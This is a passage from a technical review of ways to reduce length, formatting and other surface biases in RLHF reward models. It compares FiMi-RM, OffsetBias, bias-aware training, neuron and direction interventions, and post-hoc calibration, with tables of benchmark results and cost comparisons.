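The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If longer answers are better, it also removes the part of their reward that reflects quality.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to 33 scalar reward models on RewardBench. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The method raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points when combined with a small fixed penalty per character. A version that used the number of Markdown lists instead of length raised it by 1.86 points.

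FiMi-RM, which Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, builds the correction into training. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary scalar reward model, which picks up a length bias.
2. Train a small second model that sees only an answer's length and learns to predict the reward model's score.
3. Continue training the reward model on the preference labels, with an added penalty for any correlation between its scores and the second model's predictions.

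During the third step, training switches between the two models every eight updates, so the second model can follow changes in the bias. The reward model's loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse)) + |correlation of r with the length-based prediction|

Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 30,000 human comparisons and tested them on about 5,000 others:

| Base model | Reward model | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | Gap | All pairs |
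|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 23.8 points | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 7.9 points | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 33.2 points | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 2.7 points | 67.3% |

The gap shrank by two thirds or more, with almost no change in overall accuracy. The better answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs. If it were longer in half of them, FiMi-RM would be 0.9 points more accurate than the ordinary model with Qwen and 3.5 points with Gemma.

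The correction also affected the answers that users would see. When the Qwen reward models picked the best of eight answers, the correction reduced the average length of the chosen answers from 638 to 543 characters and raised their length-controlled win rate from 68.3% to 72.6%.

The second model's predictions rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a fixed penalty per token would deduct too much from long answers. But FiMi-RM also pushes the correlation toward zero, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be the wrong target, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

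### Training on worse answers that look better

If a bias comes from training data in which the better answer usually has a certain feature, developers can counter it by adding pairs in which the worse answer has that feature. Suppose the longer answer wins 80 of 100 comparisons. Adding 25 pairs in which the longer answer loses lowers its share of wins to 64%. Adding 60 instead lowers it to 50%, where length no longer predicts the winner.

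Park and colleagues built a training set of this kind, called OffsetBias, in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 changes a request slightly, for example from pruning roses in winter to pruning them in summer. A weaker model answers the original request and GPT-4 answers the changed one, so the polished answer is off topic for the original request. In the second, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes a fluent answer with a deliberate fault, such as a description of the kookaburra that calls it native to Korea. They discarded about 60% of the results as faulty or too easy, which left 8,504 pairs.

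They added these pairs to the 268,000 examples used to train their verdict-only judge. Its accuracy on the length part of EvalBiasBench rose from 76.5% to 85.3%, which is three more correct verdicts in 34 trials. The scalar model FsfairX improved much more, from 41.2% to 82.4%, or from 7 to 14 correct out of 17 comparisons, each counted once.

FsfairX got worse on another part of the benchmark, falling from 11 correct comparisons out of 12 to 7. In that part, the wrong answer repeats familiar knowledge that doesn't fit the question, such as the usual meaning of an idiom. GPT-4 wrote almost 88% of the worse answers in OffsetBias, so a model could also learn to reject answers that sound like GPT-4. Park and colleagues warn that a set of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction and recommend using it only alongside ordinary preference data.

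Zhou and colleagues target particular biases in what they call bias-aware training. For most of the twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench, GPT-4o writes an extra wrong answer that displays the bias. The scalar model then learns to score the better answer above both the ordinary worse answer and the biased one:

loss = −log [ e^(r(better)/τ) / ( e^(r(better)/τ) + e^(r(worse)/τ) + e^(r(biased)/τ) ) ]

The constant τ, which they set to 0.5, controls how strongly score differences affect the loss. Suppose the better answer scores 2 and the ordinary worse one scores 1. With only these two answers, the loss is 0.13. Adding a biased wrong answer that also scores 2 raises the loss to 0.76, and training then mainly lowers that answer's score.

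The generative judge again imitates GPT-4o's reasoning before reinforcement learning, this time with debiasing pairs among its training data.

### How far each kind of model can be corrected

These are the results on JudgeBiasBench before and after bias-aware training:

| Model | Training | Bias sensitivity rate | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative judge, Qwen2.5-7B | none | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
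| Generative judge, Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Generative judge, Qwen2.5-7B | bias-aware | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Scalar model, Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary pairs | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Scalar model, Qwen2.5-7B | bias-aware | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Scalar model, Llama 3.1 8B | ordinary pairs | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Scalar model, Llama 3.1 8B | bias-aware | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

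The scalar models started with more bias than the generative judge and ended at about the same level, although they were trained without written rationales. Most of the Qwen scalar model's improvement came from the added answers. Training on them with the original loss cut its rate from 33.3% to 14.4%, and switching to the new loss lowered it only to 12.2%.

The table doesn't show which kind of model ended up less biased, because the judge's average again includes three extra biases. If the judge averaged below about 8% on those three, its average on the other nine was higher than the Qwen scalar model's 12.2%. Zhou and colleagues also don't give separate figures for length after training.

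The improvement is probably due in part to the similarity between the training and test data. Both use the same list of biases and have a language model add the surface feature to a worse answer. When Zhou and colleagues instead trained the Qwen scalar model with OffsetBias, which doesn't follow that list, its rate fell only from 33.3% to 29.6%.

The last two columns suggest that the training overcorrected. The rewriting puts the surface feature in the worse answer, and an unbiased model should be about equally accurate before and after it. All 18 released judges in the benchmark were less accurate on the rewritten pairs, but all three models with bias-aware training were 5.0 to 6.5 points more accurate. These three may have learned to penalize length, formatting and confidence. The bias sensitivity rate can't show this because it counts only verdicts that become wrong.

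More correction can also make results worse. The generative judge was trained on one debiasing pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, its bias rate was slightly higher (11.9%) and its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 79.7% to 75.2%.

### Changing internal signals at scoring time

Developers can also change a reward model's internal activity as it scores answers, without changing its weights. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* does this with a method called CIRM, which runs 500 comparisons from RewardBench through the model and records how active each neuron is at the end of each answer. CIRM then identifies the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with length or with one of four other surface features. When the model scores new answers, CIRM holds these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median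 activity.

In one example, FsfairX gave −3.03 to a long, formatted explanation of why leaves change color that included a made-up "autumn hormone", and −3.05 to a short, correct one. With CIRM, the scores were −3.13 and −3.06, so the correct answer scored higher.

Such reversals were rare. The same work applied several corrections to FsfairX and tested them on RM-Bench, where style favors the correct answer in the easy pairs and the wrong one in the hard pairs:

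| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | +38.6 points | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | +22.8 points | 73.0% |
| Post-hoc calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −20.4 points | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | +39.9 points | 71.2% |

CIRM did not change the bias. Post-hoc calibration turned a strong preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones, and average accuracy does not show this reversal. On GRM, a smaller reward model, the same calibration cut the gap from 41.0 points to 2.6. The results may differ because the method pools answers to all questions. Length can relate to score differently across questions than among answers to the same question, and only the relationship within a question matters when the model compares two answers to it.

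*One Bias After Another* removes a single direction from the model's internal state instead of fixing individual neurons. The researchers average the final-layer states for verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. For each new answer with state h, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

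corrected h = h − (p · h) p

If the state had only two components, (3, 4), and the verbosity direction were (1, 0), the corrected state would be (0, 4). The model would then compute its score from the corrected state.

They tested five reward models on school mathematics questions and found that the correction narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose correct answers without making the models less accurate. They also built a direction for hedging. Before the correction, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing the direction reduced this drop in all five models. The models still scored the direct answer higher on questions they had ranked correctly without hedging, and scored the hedged answer higher on questions they had got wrong.

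Biases toward agreeing with the user's opinions and toward a particular language model's style were harder to remove because neither corresponded well to a single direction.

### Models that prefer concise wrong answers

The mathematics test in *One Bias After Another* also shows the effect a correction in training can have. Llama 3.1 8B generated a correct answer and a wrong answer to each question. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words.

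Several newer reward models chose the correct answer over a shorter wrong one less often when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity. Part of the penalty for padded answers may be deserved if the language model made mistakes while padding them. But removing the verbosity direction reduced the penalty, which suggests that much of it was a reaction to verbosity itself.

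### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Even a correction that removes exactly the right amount of length bias can make another bias worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with a length penalty. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model, and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times.

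The length penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the language model express more confidence and give fewer correct answers to the open-ended questions in TriviaQA. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Reinforcement learning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

For example, suppose a language model's answers are 40% long and hedged, 40% short and confident, 10% long and confident, and 10% short and hedged. The reward model gives one undeserved point for length and one for confidence. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 61%.

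If the point for length is removed but the point for confidence stays, training raises the share of confident answers to 73%. The two biases had partly cancelled out because long answers were mostly hedged.

The same work proves that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or strengthens another bias, even if the true quality of every answer is known. To tell these apart, developers have to look at the answers a language model gives after training on the corrected rewards. Of the 30 published corrections surveyed, none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. FiMi-RM and post-hoc calibration led to shorter answers with higher length-controlled win rates, but those results don't measure how confident the answers sound.

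### Rationales that praise brevity

A reward model trained on rationales to score long answers lower affects a language model in the same way as one with a length penalty, because the language model learns only from the rewards. Like a length penalty, rationales that favor brevity could therefore lead to a preference for concise wrong answers or to more confident answers.

The second risk is plausible because the rationales that Just and colleagues used often praise directness as well as conciseness, and an answer without hedges is more direct. Just and colleagues did not measure whether their language model's shorter answers were also more confident. The model's small gain on TriviaQA is some evidence against a loss of accuracy like the one the length penalty caused.

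Specific rationales may have an advantage over a length penalty because they can identify a particular sentence as irrelevant, while the penalty deducts the same amount for an irrelevant sentence as for a necessary warning of the same length. A reward model that learns to tell the two apart could mark down irrelevant sentences without penalizing useful detail.

### Rationales and debiasing pairs together

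Zhou and colleagues come close to testing rationales and a correction both separately and together. They trained versions of their generative judge with and without the first stage, in which it imitates GPT-4o's reasoning, and with and without debiasing pairs:

| Imitates GPT-4o's reasoning first | Reinforcement learning | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|
| no | none | 26.9% |
| yes | none | 26.4% |
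| yes | ordinary pairs only | 20.7% |
| no | with debiasing pairs | 12.7% |
| yes | with debiasing pairs | 10.8% |

Adding debiasing pairs lowered the rate by 9.9 points, and adding the imitation stage to those pairs lowered it by another 1.9. Imitation alone made almost no difference. Most of the reduction therefore came from the pairs, though the reasoning may have helped a little. Zhou and colleagues give only one figure for each setting, so the 1.9-point drop could come from chance differences between training runs.

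The table lacks a judge trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary pairs without the imitation stage, so it can't show how much of the fall from 26.9% to 20.7% came from the reasoning and how much from practice at judging. The judge that skipped imitation may still have written reasons before its verdicts. These rates average over all twelve biases, so the effect on length could be different.

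### Costs and comparisons

The methods need very different amounts of material and computation:

| Method | Extra material | Extra training | Extra work per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc calibration | a few hundred scored answers | none | one subtraction |
| FiMi-RM | none | further training with a small second model | none |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 pairs, from about 21,000 generated | retraining | none |
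| CIRM | 500 comparisons and 100 trial settings | none | fixing under 2% of neurons |
| Rationales, scalar model | an explanation for each comparison | retraining | none if they are only a training target |
| Rationales, generative judge | an explanation for each comparison | retraining | writing the reasons |

Post-hoc calibration requires by far the least computation. Huang and colleagues corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor. A generative judge that wrote 200 tokens of reasoning for each of those answers would have to produce 60 million tokens. If a developer already needed the judge's reasoning for other purposes, such as checking mathematics, not all of that computation would be for reducing bias.

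How well the methods work is harder to compare. With Qwen, FiMi-RM reduced the gap between pairs whose better answer was longer and pairs whose better answer was shorter from 23.8 points to 7.9. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, writing reasons was associated with a gap of 9.2 points instead of 35.9. But the FiMi-RM models learned from ordinary human preferences, while the judges in the other experiment learned from mathematics problems with a planted bias in every training pair. The scores on EvalBiasBench and JudgeBiasBench come from different answers and measures, so they can't be ranked against each other or against these gaps. The RM-Bench results for FsfairX and the JudgeBiasBench results for Qwen2.5-7B allow more reliable comparisons because each set uses the same base model and test.

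### Biases that nobody has listed

Most direct corrections require developers to know which biases they are correcting. FiMi-RM corrects for length, CIRM for five surface features, and bias-aware training for twelve biases. A rationale that points out a wrong date could teach a reward model to check dates, which would help it mark down answers with wrong dates, whatever their surface features.

Training on preference pairs without rationales can have a similar effect. Park and colleagues designed OffsetBias to target errors rather than particular biases. One part of EvalBiasBench tests whether a judge prefers an invented summary when the user asked for a summary but forgot to include the text. After training on OffsetBias, their judge gave 24 correct verdicts in 26 trials, up from 9. The scalar model FsfairX, however, fell from 14 to 12, so the benefit was not reliable.

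Researchers could test whether rationales reduce bias any further by adding explanations of the deliberate errors to the OffsetBias pairs and training a second reward model on them. The explanations should help most with long answers, where the error could be in any of many sentences.
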